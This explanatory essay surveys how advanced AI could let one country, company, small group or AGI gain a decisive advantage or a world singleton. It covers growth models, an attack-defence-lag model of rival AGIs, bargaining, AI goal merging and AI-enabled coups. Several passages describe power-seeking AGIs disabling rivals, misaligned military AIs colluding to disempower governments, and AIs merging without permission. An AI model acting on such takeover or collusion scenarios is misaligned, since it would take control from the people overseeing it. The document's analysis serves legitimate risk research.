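Christiano gave his own objections in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread, partly because their inventors make more money by selling them widely. He also argued that a small group that keeps its technology to itself eventually falls behind, because it does less research than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

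In the discussion that followed, one reader replied that a project wouldn't need half the world economy if it could take over a few armies or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold improvement would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He added that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company would be to get away with stealing from everyone else.

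The starting point for this calculation has changed a lot since 2014. A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion. In a securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which implies costs of about $70 billion a year. To reach the same $10 trillion, a company of that size would need to become about 140 times more productive, which is still an enormous jump but much smaller than 10,000-fold. Christiano later accepted, in a remark quoted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that a major country could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. His objection mainly applies to companies and other small groups.

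*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, finds that a single advance rarely brings more than about ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. The group suggests that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a sudden jump that large. It finds the arguments for expecting one from AGI unconvincing but does not consider the question settled.

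A lead can also become large without any jump. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separates the claim that AGI will appear suddenly from the claim that AI will improve explosively once AGI exists, and considers the first less likely. If AGI appeared suddenly, its developer would have a large lead at once. If AGI appeared gradually but then improved explosively, a small existing lead could become a large one. In Bostrom's equation, for example, progress is smooth throughout, but the advantage from a three-month lead still grows from 12 percent to 33-fold. Evidence that technology rarely jumps is therefore a much stronger argument against AGI appearing suddenly than against a lead widening.

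### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, if its economy grew until everyone else's was tiny by comparison. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If all countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes don't change. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which increases its output further. Davidson expects this feedback to speed up growth, although most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

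The simplest version assumes that a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Starting from an output of Y₀, its output at time t is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

The constant k sets the speed. With k = 0.01, two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1 develop as follows:

| Time | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 to 1 |
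| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 to 1 |

By time 49, the larger country produces 98 percent of their combined output. It has taken nothing from the smaller country, which has also nearly doubled in size. The formula reaches infinity at time 50, so it can only describe a limited period, but the gap becomes very large before then.

The calculation assumes that the two countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology. But countries that trade freely grow together, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States has about 25 percent of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75 percent could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output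 grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country can make everything it needs, however. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Forethought's essay treats this as a temporary setback. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half the total would still have more than half afterwards. If its economy then doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or use the threat of ending trade to get better terms.

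Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle to a lasting lead. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. To stop copying, a government would have to prevent its own companies from making very profitable sales abroad. Those sales would be especially attractive because AI can supply expertise, while most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside any one country. For example, American AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany.

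Forming a bloc to outgrow rivals also risks setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal powers form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson doesn't find this very worrying when a shared ideology holds the bloc together, or when the bloc is a single country whose government can stop parts of it from breaking away.

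Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Such an effort would most likely come from a group of allies extending their existing limits on chip exports. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also attempt it.

Davidson is more doubtful that a company could do this alone, because it would need more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world combined. He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double its capital every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. Davidson first compared this with a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, but later decided that a company could grow faster than that if its AI had already improved itself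 a great deal.

### How fast rivals could copy superintelligent technology

Kokotajlo responded to Davidson by returning to his earlier point about leaks. If one country is progressing at 100 times the normal speed, a product that foreign engineers need a year to take apart and copy will be obsolete by the time they finish. He also expected spying to become much harder, because few or no people would know the important secrets once AI systems were doing the research. He thought that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

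Davidson replied that other countries would also have powerful AI. If AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should make copying at least that much faster, because copying is the same kind of work with more clues to start from. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if both sides had equally good AI, but he was imagining a period when one side's AI was better. Their remaining disagreement is largely about timing. If AI research speeds up and then levels off before robots and factories have had time to multiply, rivals would get equally good AI and could still compete in building the new economy. If robots and factories multiply while AI research is still speeding up, as Kokotajlo expects, a leader with a six-month head start could have most of the useful factories before anyone catches up.

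They also disagreed about how much existing companies could demand. ASML might refuse to help the leader unless it received a large share of the profits, since it could wait a few months and work with a rival. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could get around this by hiring away ASML's staff, buying from its suppliers or stealing its data. Davidson doubted these methods would work in time, because suppliers would need months to produce enough parts, and some of ASML's knowledge is on offline computers or only in people's heads.

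Economic size might still not give the leader control. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't simply give either country orders, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that an economy so far ahead would probably also develop the technology to disable those weapons. If so, the leader would have to disable its rivals' weapons to gain control, which is much more aggressive than outproducing them.

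### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The closest historical example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. As Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes it, a country that expects its rival to have the bomb next year can attack now or give up its advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947. The United States didn't, and the Cold War followed. The essay argues that the temptation would be greater with superintelligence, which might let a country replace a rival government without bloodshed.

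The example would be better evidence of restraint if the American advantage had clearly been decisive. The United States had only a few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. American leaders may have held back partly because they weren't sure of winning.

KatjaGrace reports that Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI to be more likely than a human group to use its advantage, partly because people are usually cautious about large gambles. Most governments would turn down an even chance of ruling the world if the alternative was destruction, but an AI that cared only about the size of its future resources might accept. Kokotajlo suggested that a project with an aligned AI might use its world-dominating power only to help the United Nations ban unauthorised AGI projects. Even this modest use would stop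 rivals from catching up.

### How far apart developers are in late 2026

No company has a large lead among released models. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the overall ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's next model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so the real gaps could be larger or smaller than the ranking suggests.

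The American lead over China is much smaller in AI models than in computing power. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed American ones. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Because Moonshot published the model, a country with suitable hardware but no AI industry can also be only some months behind. For now, this limits how far any leader can get ahead of the rest of the world.

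A few months will matter more if AI improves faster. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The formula 2^(L/d) shows what a fixed lag is worth at that speed, and at half that speed for comparison:

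| Lag | Leader's advantage if horizons double every 7.2 months | Leader's advantage if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |

At the current speed, a project six months ahead can handle tasks about three times as long as its rival can. That is a valuable commercial advantage but far short of world domination. A six-month lead would give a hundredfold advantage only if horizons doubled about every 27 days. Even then, the advantage would be measured only on software tasks, whereas Kokotajlo's historical argument was about technology in general, including ships, aircraft and factories.

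The lag could also change as progress speeds up. If everyone speeds up by using the same public models and published research, Kokotajlo's correction applies, and followers should catch up in less time. But rivals don't get the same benefit when the leader speeds up by using private AI systems in its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found some evidence of this, estimating that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with research. Other companies use AI in their research too, so this doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from them.

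Leading companies also still sell powerful models to the public, rather than going quiet as Kokotajlo imagined. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, which would be hard to meet without sales. But companies do keep some research secret. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. If one company started to pull away, outsiders might not find out until it released a much better model or used one in a way they couldn't miss.

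## A model of attack, defence and lag

A lead of a few months could be decisive or nearly worthless, depending on how long it takes to disable a rival. *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, explores this with a simple model in which two AGIs appear one after the other. The first tries to disable the second, which tries to protect itself in time. They use "AGI" more narrowly than most writers, to mean a general AI that plans strategically and seeks power. They think humanity would probably be safer with many AGIs than with one, so they also suggest ways to make it more likely that several survive.

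### The condition for one survivor

The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- **Takeoff time (T)** runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. It need not be superintelligent by then.
- **Lag (L)** is the time between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- **Attack time (A)** is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place.
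- **Defence time (D)** is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Start counting when the first AGI begins its takeoff. It can attack at time T + A. The second AGI starts L later, so its defence is ready at L + T + D. Only one AGI survives if the attack comes first:

T + A < L + T + D

T appears on both sides, so it cancels:

A < L + D

The defender has to make up for its late start. If an attack takes 100 days to prepare and the lag is 30 days, a defence that takes 80 days is ready 10 days too late, even though it is quicker to prepare than the attack.

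### Whether takeoff speed really drops out

Both AGIs have the same takeoff time, so the second finishes exactly L after the first, whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years. This seems to contradict the usual view, paraphrased by Kokotajlo, that a sudden takeoff favours a single winner. It also seems at odds with Bostrom's example of a six-month lead that becomes decisive because progress speeds up late in takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that the shape of takeoff is irrelevant in their model, because an attack succeeds whenever no defence is ready, however small the attacker's advantage in ability.

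The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a fast takeoff can change the other quantities. If it produces more capable AGIs, both attacks and defences will probably take less time. The condition for one survivor is equivalent to A − D < L. Suppose an attack takes 120 days, a defence takes 20 and the lag is 90. The difference is 100 days, more than the lag, so both AGIs survive. If greater ability halves the attack and defence times, the difference falls to 50 days and only one survives.

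Slowing both attack and defence has the opposite effect, which is why the draft proposes limiting AGIs' access to resources. In its example, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker just wins. If scarcer resources make attack and defence both take 50% longer, the difference between them grows from 50 to 75, which is more than the lag, so the defender is ready in time.

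Giving both AGIs the same takeoff time also means that the follower cannot catch up by taking off faster. If it could copy the leader's methods and save 60 days of a year-long takeoff, a 90-day lag would shrink to 30. In a week-long takeoff, it could save at most a week. Slow takeoff therefore does favour several survivors once takeoff times can differ. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note another reason takeoff times might differ, which is that the extra work of aligning an AI could leave it slightly less capable than an unaligned one.

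### From times to probabilities

Nobody knows these times, so the draft offers two ways to work with guesses. The simpler one ranks attack time, defence time and lag, which gives six possible orderings. If either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, then the lag and defence time added together are longer too, and only one AGI survives. If the attack time is the longest of the three, the ranking alone doesn't determine the outcome.

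The draft's illustration imagines someone who is confident that the lag will be months and that attacks and defences will take days, with a defence taking about half as long as an attack:

| Ordering, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One survivor |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One survivor |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One survivor |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One survivor |
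| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on lag plus defence |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on lag plus defence |

The probabilities of the four settled orderings add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the chance of one survivor. Almost all of it comes from the two orderings in which the lag is longest. The figure mostly reflects the assumption that the lag lasts months and an attack takes days. Assuming that attacks take years would give a very different answer.

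The more precise method assigns a probability distribution to each of the three times. In an invented example, the lag (L) has a mean of 90 days and a standard deviation of 20, the attack time (A) has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 30, and the defence time (D) has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. If the three are independent and normally distributed, L + D − A is also normally distributed. Its mean is 90 + 20 − 120 = −10 days, and its standard deviation is the square root of 20² + 10² + 30², or about 37. Only one AGI survives if L + D − A is above zero, which happens about 39 percent of the time. Halving the mean lag to 45 days lowers the mean of L + D − A to −55 and the chance of a single survivor to about 7 percent.

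| Example | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of one survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the draft | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Almost 100% |
| From the draft | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | 0.3% |
| Invented | 90 (20) | 120 (30) | 20 (10) | 39% |
| Invented, lag halved | 45 (20) | 120 (30) | 20 (10) | 7% |
| Invented, attack and defence times halved | 90 (20) | 60 (15) | 10 (5) | 94% |

Standard deviations are in brackets. The rankings would have been a poor guide to the first invented case because they give a lower bound of only about 20 percent, half the actual figure.

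Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use cybersecurity research to make a provisional case that defence will take longer than attack, which would guarantee a single survivor whatever the lag. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, so the attacker has the advantage when both sides have invested little. But a defender that invests enough to find and fix nearly every weakness may gain the advantage. An AGI could presumably invest a great deal, and the draft suggests that engineers could also fix weaknesses before its release. This makes the case that attackers have the advantage look less secure than the draft suggests.

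The lag depends partly on the number of projects, since more projects leave smaller gaps between one and the next. Sudden jumps in ability would lengthen the lag. Today's gaps of some months would be more than enough time for an attack that took days, but they would matter little if an attack took years and a defence took weeks.

### Letting the AGIs choose

In the basic model the leader always attacks and the follower always defends. The first extension lets them weigh the consequences. If p is the leader's estimate of its chance of winning, it attacks when:

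p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to the leader, peace 50 and a failed attack 40. The leader then attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 17 percent. It therefore attacks with the 90-day lag, which gives it a 39 percent chance, but not with the 45-day lag, which gives it 7 percent. If failure is worth 0 because rivals retaliate or stop trading, the leader needs a chance above 50 percent and doesn't attack with either lag.

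This extension makes several survivors more likely, but only if a failed attack harms the attacker enough. The follower could also choose not to defend, which would make that outcome less likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it would almost always defend, because the resources spent on defence are a small loss compared with permanent defeat. They suggest making failed attacks worse for the attacker, or designing AGIs that gain little from total victory, for example because they care much less about the distant future.

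Next, the draft lets either AGI attack, defend or do something else. The follower's attack succeeds only if L + A < D, because the lag counts against the attacker. In the 90-day example, the follower would need about 210 days to attack a leader that could defend itself in 20, and it would risk being caught without a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the follower will nearly always defend and that the leader has little reason to defend, so letting the AGIs choose their roles changes almost nothing.

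This relies on a failed attack being about as good for the leader as a successful defence. But a leader that has spent its time on a failed attack has no defence if the follower later strikes back. The online essay *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that if defence is easier than offence, building defences makes at least as much sense as attacking first. If that is right, choice of role could make several survivors more likely than the draft allows.

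Uncertainty about who leads has a larger effect. This example uses the same invented values, with surviving behind a defence worth 45 and destruction worth 0. An AGI that is certain it leads expects about 64 from attacking, 50 from other projects and 45 from defending, so it attacks. If it instead thinks it is equally likely to be leading or following, and expects whichever AGI is ahead to attack and the other to defend, attacking is worth about 32, because half the time a faster rival destroys it first. Defending is worth about 36 and other projects 25, so it defends. The real leader may also defend, in which case both AGIs survive.

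The last extension adds more AGIs. An AGI trying to be the sole survivor has to beat all the others and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 39 percent chance against each of three rivals, it would beat all three only about 6 percent of the time. More rivals also mean more possible attackers, which gives each AGI another reason to defend. But the chances would not be independent if the rivals ran similar software, since one attack might work against all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend variety among AGIs for this reason, though they admit that variety could make it harder to align them all by the same method.

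### The assumptions behind the result

Even with these extensions, the model covers only AGIs that act independently and seek power. If the most advanced AI systems follow orders, the government or company that controls the leading system decides whether it attacks, and the attack time has to include the time people take to decide.

The assumption of permanent defeat is more doubtful. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, points out that an AGI could be better at cyberwar than anyone today and still be unable to leave an enemy defenceless. Machines with no network connection, for example, would be hard to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that states could eliminate a rival's AI programme. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) suggests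 that a victim may also resist during an attack. These points make a single survivor less likely. But the model also treats a completed defence as permanent, and a leader that kept improving might eventually get through it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing certain victory with a probability, such as:

chance that the leader wins = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower use in the conflict, and m sets how much an advantage affects the chance of winning. If we use overall ability instead of computing power and set m to 1, a leader 12 percent more capable wins 53 percent of the time, and one 33 times as capable wins 97 percent of the time. Those were the smallest and largest advantages that a three-month lead produced in Bostrom's growth equation. The leader's chance of winning therefore again depends on the shape of takeoff, as the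 draft acknowledges.

The model also ends after one round, so a defeated AGI can't retaliate. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the threat of a second strike was central to preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither country could have blocked a large nuclear attack, so neither had a defence in the model's sense, but their ability to destroy each other in return protected both.

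The AGIs in the model also can't make deals or form coalitions. War is wasteful, so rivals usually have some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that they may still fight if they hide their real strength or can't trust each other to keep a promise. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would arise between AGIs. If a follower gave up resources in exchange for peace, the leader could take them and attack later from a stronger position. But with several followers, the first to complete a defence could share it with the others, and they would all be safe sooner than in the model. Trade could also give the leader a reason to keep its promises.

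The model also leaves out people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set aside the possibility that humanity refuses to build power-seeking AGIs, or finds and disables them. They also advise against using the model for a war between people and an AGI, since people have no takeoff time. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes how a group that fears a rival's AGI might change the outcome by trying to capture that AGI or build its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models an earlier stage, when states decide whether to race. In one case, both states race even though they expect ruin, because each fears the other's advantage more.

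Leaving people out also means that the model's count of surviving AGIs does not measure polarity. A lone AGI would not be a singleton if armed governments could still defy it.

### Later versions

The model seems never to have got beyond a draft. Goldstein's list of work on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, includes no published version. The Center for AI Safety, whose fellowship supported the draft, lists a journal for another paper by the pair in its profile *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, but none for this one.

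The draft suggests giving AGIs less information about their rivals, so that a leader is less sure an attack would work. Goldstein's later paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies Fearon's approach to conflict between AIs and people, instead recommends measuring AI capabilities better, because war is more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win. The draft anticipates this tension in a footnote, explaining that better information prevents wars only if the rivals can strike a bargain and keep it. If AGIs could do that, keeping them ignorant of one another's strength might cause an attack rather than prevent one.

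## Singletons formed by treaty, merger or seizure of a state

Powers that can make and keep deals, unlike the AGIs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, might form a singleton without a war. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this "unification by treaty" and sees large gains in it, since the members could avoid wars and arms races and settle space together instead of racing for it. He had argued in 2005 that a singleton formed before anyone gains a decisive lead could share wealth more equally than one formed by whoever gains that lead.

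### Why a bargain can beat a war

Suppose two powers dispute resources worth 100. The stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. The winner would get 80, so the stronger power expects 0.6 × 80 = 48 from fighting and the weaker expects 0.4 × 80 = 32. Peace would save the 20 that the war would destroy, so any peaceful split that gives the stronger power more than 48 but less than 68 is better for both than war.

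The range is wider if the powers dislike risk. For example, if each values resources in proportion to their square root, a war is worth the same as a guaranteed 28.8 to the stronger power and a guaranteed 12.8 to the weaker. The range disappears if both are too confident. If the stronger power puts its chances of winning at 75 percent and the weaker at 55, they expect 60 and 44 from fighting, so no split of 100 can satisfy both.

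Even powers that agree about the odds may fight if they expect the odds to change. Suppose the stronger power's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent next year. It could then expect 72 from a war and would break any deal that gave it less, leaving the weaker power with at most 28. The weaker power can expect 32 from fighting now, so it fights, although both would have preferred a binding 60 to 40 split. This is the problem with promises that Fearon described. Advanced AI could make it worse, because a lead of a few months might change the odds quickly.

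### Making the bargain hold

States have no police force above them, so they rely on inspections and the threat of retaliation to enforce treaties. Two nuclear powers might both be safer without their weapons, but each would worry that the other had hidden a few. Inspectors can reduce that worry, but governments are reluctant to let foreigners see their secrets. An AI inspector might avoid this problem by reading everything, reporting only whether the country had broken the treaty, and then deleting what it had read. But both sides would have to trust the inspector and be sure that it had seen everything.

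AI development would be one of the harder things to inspect. Big data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but a small team could discover a better training method without anyone outside noticing. If methods mattered more than hardware, a treaty that limited only hardware could leave a cheat with a large advantage.

AI systems might also be able to bind themselves to agreements. The online essay *Paths to singleton* suggests that one AI could negotiate another's surrender, with the terms guaranteed by reputation or by changes that the winner makes to its own goals. People can't change their goals at will, so a king who promises mercy may change his mind after a city surrenders. But an AI would have to prove that it had made the change and had kept no unchanged copy elsewhere. Nobody can yet reliably read a neural network's goals from its weights, so today's systems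 could not offer that proof.

### Merging goals

Two AI systems could avoid having to trust each other by building a new one together. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with not knowing what the other side knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and staff to act in the owners' interest. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third to pursue their combined goals.

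In one version of the idea, the two AIs agree on a design for a new AI, build it somewhere both can watch, and hand over their resources a little at a time. Small steps limit what either can gain by cheating. If the two start with 60 and 40 units and hand over equal fractions, the new AI has more than either of them once each has handed over about 38 percent. After the halfway point, it has more than both combined and could punish a cheat. Finally, the two original AIs shut down.

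The new AI also needs a rule for combining the goals, and the obvious rule gives a surprising result. Suppose it maximises a weighted sum of the two goals, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to match their power. If each side simply wants as many resources as possible, moving one unit from the weaker side to the stronger adds 0.6 to the sum and takes away 0.4. The new AI would therefore go on moving units until the stronger side had everything. To get a 60 to 40 split, it could instead maximise a weighted product:

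x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4

Here x is the stronger side's share, and the product is largest when x is 0.6. *Paths to singleton* uses a simpler budget rule. If the losing AI held 30 percent of the pair's resources, the winner changes its own goals so that it wants to spend between zero and 30 percent on what the loser wanted. Both sides could do better than their shares suggest if their goals hardly compete, as when one wants to protect forests on Earth and the other to build telescopes in orbit.

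Robin Hanson suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines, like retired people in a foreign country, as long as the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace. Dai also argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that does not allow this, so safer AIs might lose out to less safe ones that can combine.

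The need for permission also makes merging less likely while governments still control their AI systems, since an American president would hardly let a military AI merge with China's. But badly misaligned systems might not ask for permission. *Could a company overpower nations?*, by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), describes how the systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they wanted different things.

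Merging also depends on AI systems having goals definite enough to combine, which is doubtful for present-day neural networks. If only two of ten powers merge, nine are left, and the merged power would become a singleton only if the others joined it or became too weak to resist.

### Organisations without a size limit

AI might remove a practical limit on the size of organisations even if no two AIs merged their goals. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) starts by asking why companies stop growing. Large companies have many advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. A group of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might need to deal with each other, while a group of 100 contains 4,950. Employees also hide information, compete for promotion and look after their own interests, so managers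 have to spend money checking on them.

If every worker were a copy of an AGI that wanted what the chief executive wanted, most of these costs would disappear, and a company could keep growing. Considering output alone, Dai saw no reason why one AGI should not run an entire economy. A country that realised this might nationalise everything, put it under one AGI loyal to a leader or a small group, and outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

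The argument is stronger for a single country than for the world. If several countries have similarly good AI, they can all reorganise in the same way, leaving a few large, very efficient powers instead of one. One country would dominate the others only if it also had better AI or more resources. Shared loyalty also doesn't solve every coordination problem. Copies in different places would still know different things and need time to tell one another, and they could all share the same flaw.

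### The trend towards larger states

States might also unite gradually, without any single treaty or technology causing it. Bostrom bases part of his case for the singleton hypothesis on the trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states. He cites *Nonzero*, in which the journalist Robert Wright argued that groups tend to grow larger over time because cooperation benefits everyone involved. The world has about 200 independent political communities today, whereas the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that it had about 600,000 in 1000 BC.

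If the number fell by the same percentage every year, it halved about every 260 years. At that rate, going from 200 to one would take roughly another 2,000 years. But the number of states has risen since 1945, which breaks that pattern. The final step would also differ from the earlier ones, because many groups united out of fear of a common enemy, and a government of the whole Earth would have no outside enemy unless people had settled space or met aliens.

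The political scientist Alexander Wendt proposed a mechanism for the trend in a 2003 article, "Why a World State Is Inevitable". He defined a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence and guessed that one would arrive within 100 to 200 years. In his account, two pressures lead to it. Weapons become more destructive, which makes war between states harder to tolerate, and people and states struggle to be recognised as equals, a demand that is never fully met while states can still attack one another. States therefore move through a series of less violent arrangements, including one in which all of them defend any member under attack, until they accept a common authority that can bind them.

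Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that Wendt's argument leaves too little room for choice, because leaders who understand where the process is heading can refuse to take the next step. Wendt answered that choices affect when and how a world state arrives, but not whether it does. That reply works only if every stopping point along the way is unstable, which is hard to show. Canada and the United States have recognised each other as equals and lived in peace for generations without a common government. Nuclear weapons may make some states safe enough to want no authority above them. The wish for recognition can also break states apart, as it often has through independence movements.

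Wendt's world state could include national armies, as long as a common authority could command them against an aggressor. It would be a singleton only if that authority could defeat an army that refused its orders. If AI takeoff comes within a few decades, a world state would be in charge at the start only if states united far faster than Wendt expected.

### Seizing a state from within

A small group could gain enormous power much more quickly by taking over an existing government. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought study, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain why advanced AI could make this easier. If AI systems loyal to one person replaced the soldiers, officials and workers on whom even dictators depend, nobody would be left to refuse an order. The leaders of an AI project might also give its systems hidden loyalties, or keep the most capable systems for themselves. Davidson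 and colleagues recommend that developers audit AI for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would keep some division of power inside the state.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. The estimate for company leaders is only about 8 percent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These are one person's estimates, with wide ranges, and some come from a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

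The 23 percent is also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and people solving alignment. If there were a 50 percent chance of both happening, the chance of the whole sequence would be about 12 percent.

Even with both conditions in place, the figure is not the probability of a singleton, because it counts people instead of top-level powers:

| World | Fewer than 25 people in control? | Singleton? |
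|---|---|---|
| One dictator rules the Earth | Yes | Yes |
| Three dictators divide the Earth, and none can overrule the others | Yes | No |
| Democratic world republic | No | Yes |
| Misaligned AI rules the Earth | Left out, because the estimate assumes alignment | Yes |

The chance of a singleton could therefore be higher or lower than 23 percent, depending partly on how often the small group would consist of rivals and on the likelihood of singletons that the estimate leaves out.

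A coup in one country also leaves all the others in place, and they would have at least three quarters of the world's income, according to figures in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. The new rulers of even the richest state would still have to conquer, outgrow or make terms with the rest. These rulers might find this easier than an elected government would. In Davidson's scenario of one country outgrowing the world, that country has to stop its companies from selling technology abroad, and a ruler with an obedient AI workforce could order them to stop. Two such rulers could also merge their states without asking anyone else.

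### The agreements proposed in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, politicians and AI developers separately proposed new international limits on AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

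OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but do not say where the first limit should be.

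| | Manchester Compact | OpenAI leaders' proposal | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Governments, starting with the G20 | AI companies | Everyone close enough to affect it |
| What it controls | AI safety and openness | How capable AI becomes | All major matters, including taxation and territory |
| Who checks | Independent experts | Nobody named | The top agency |
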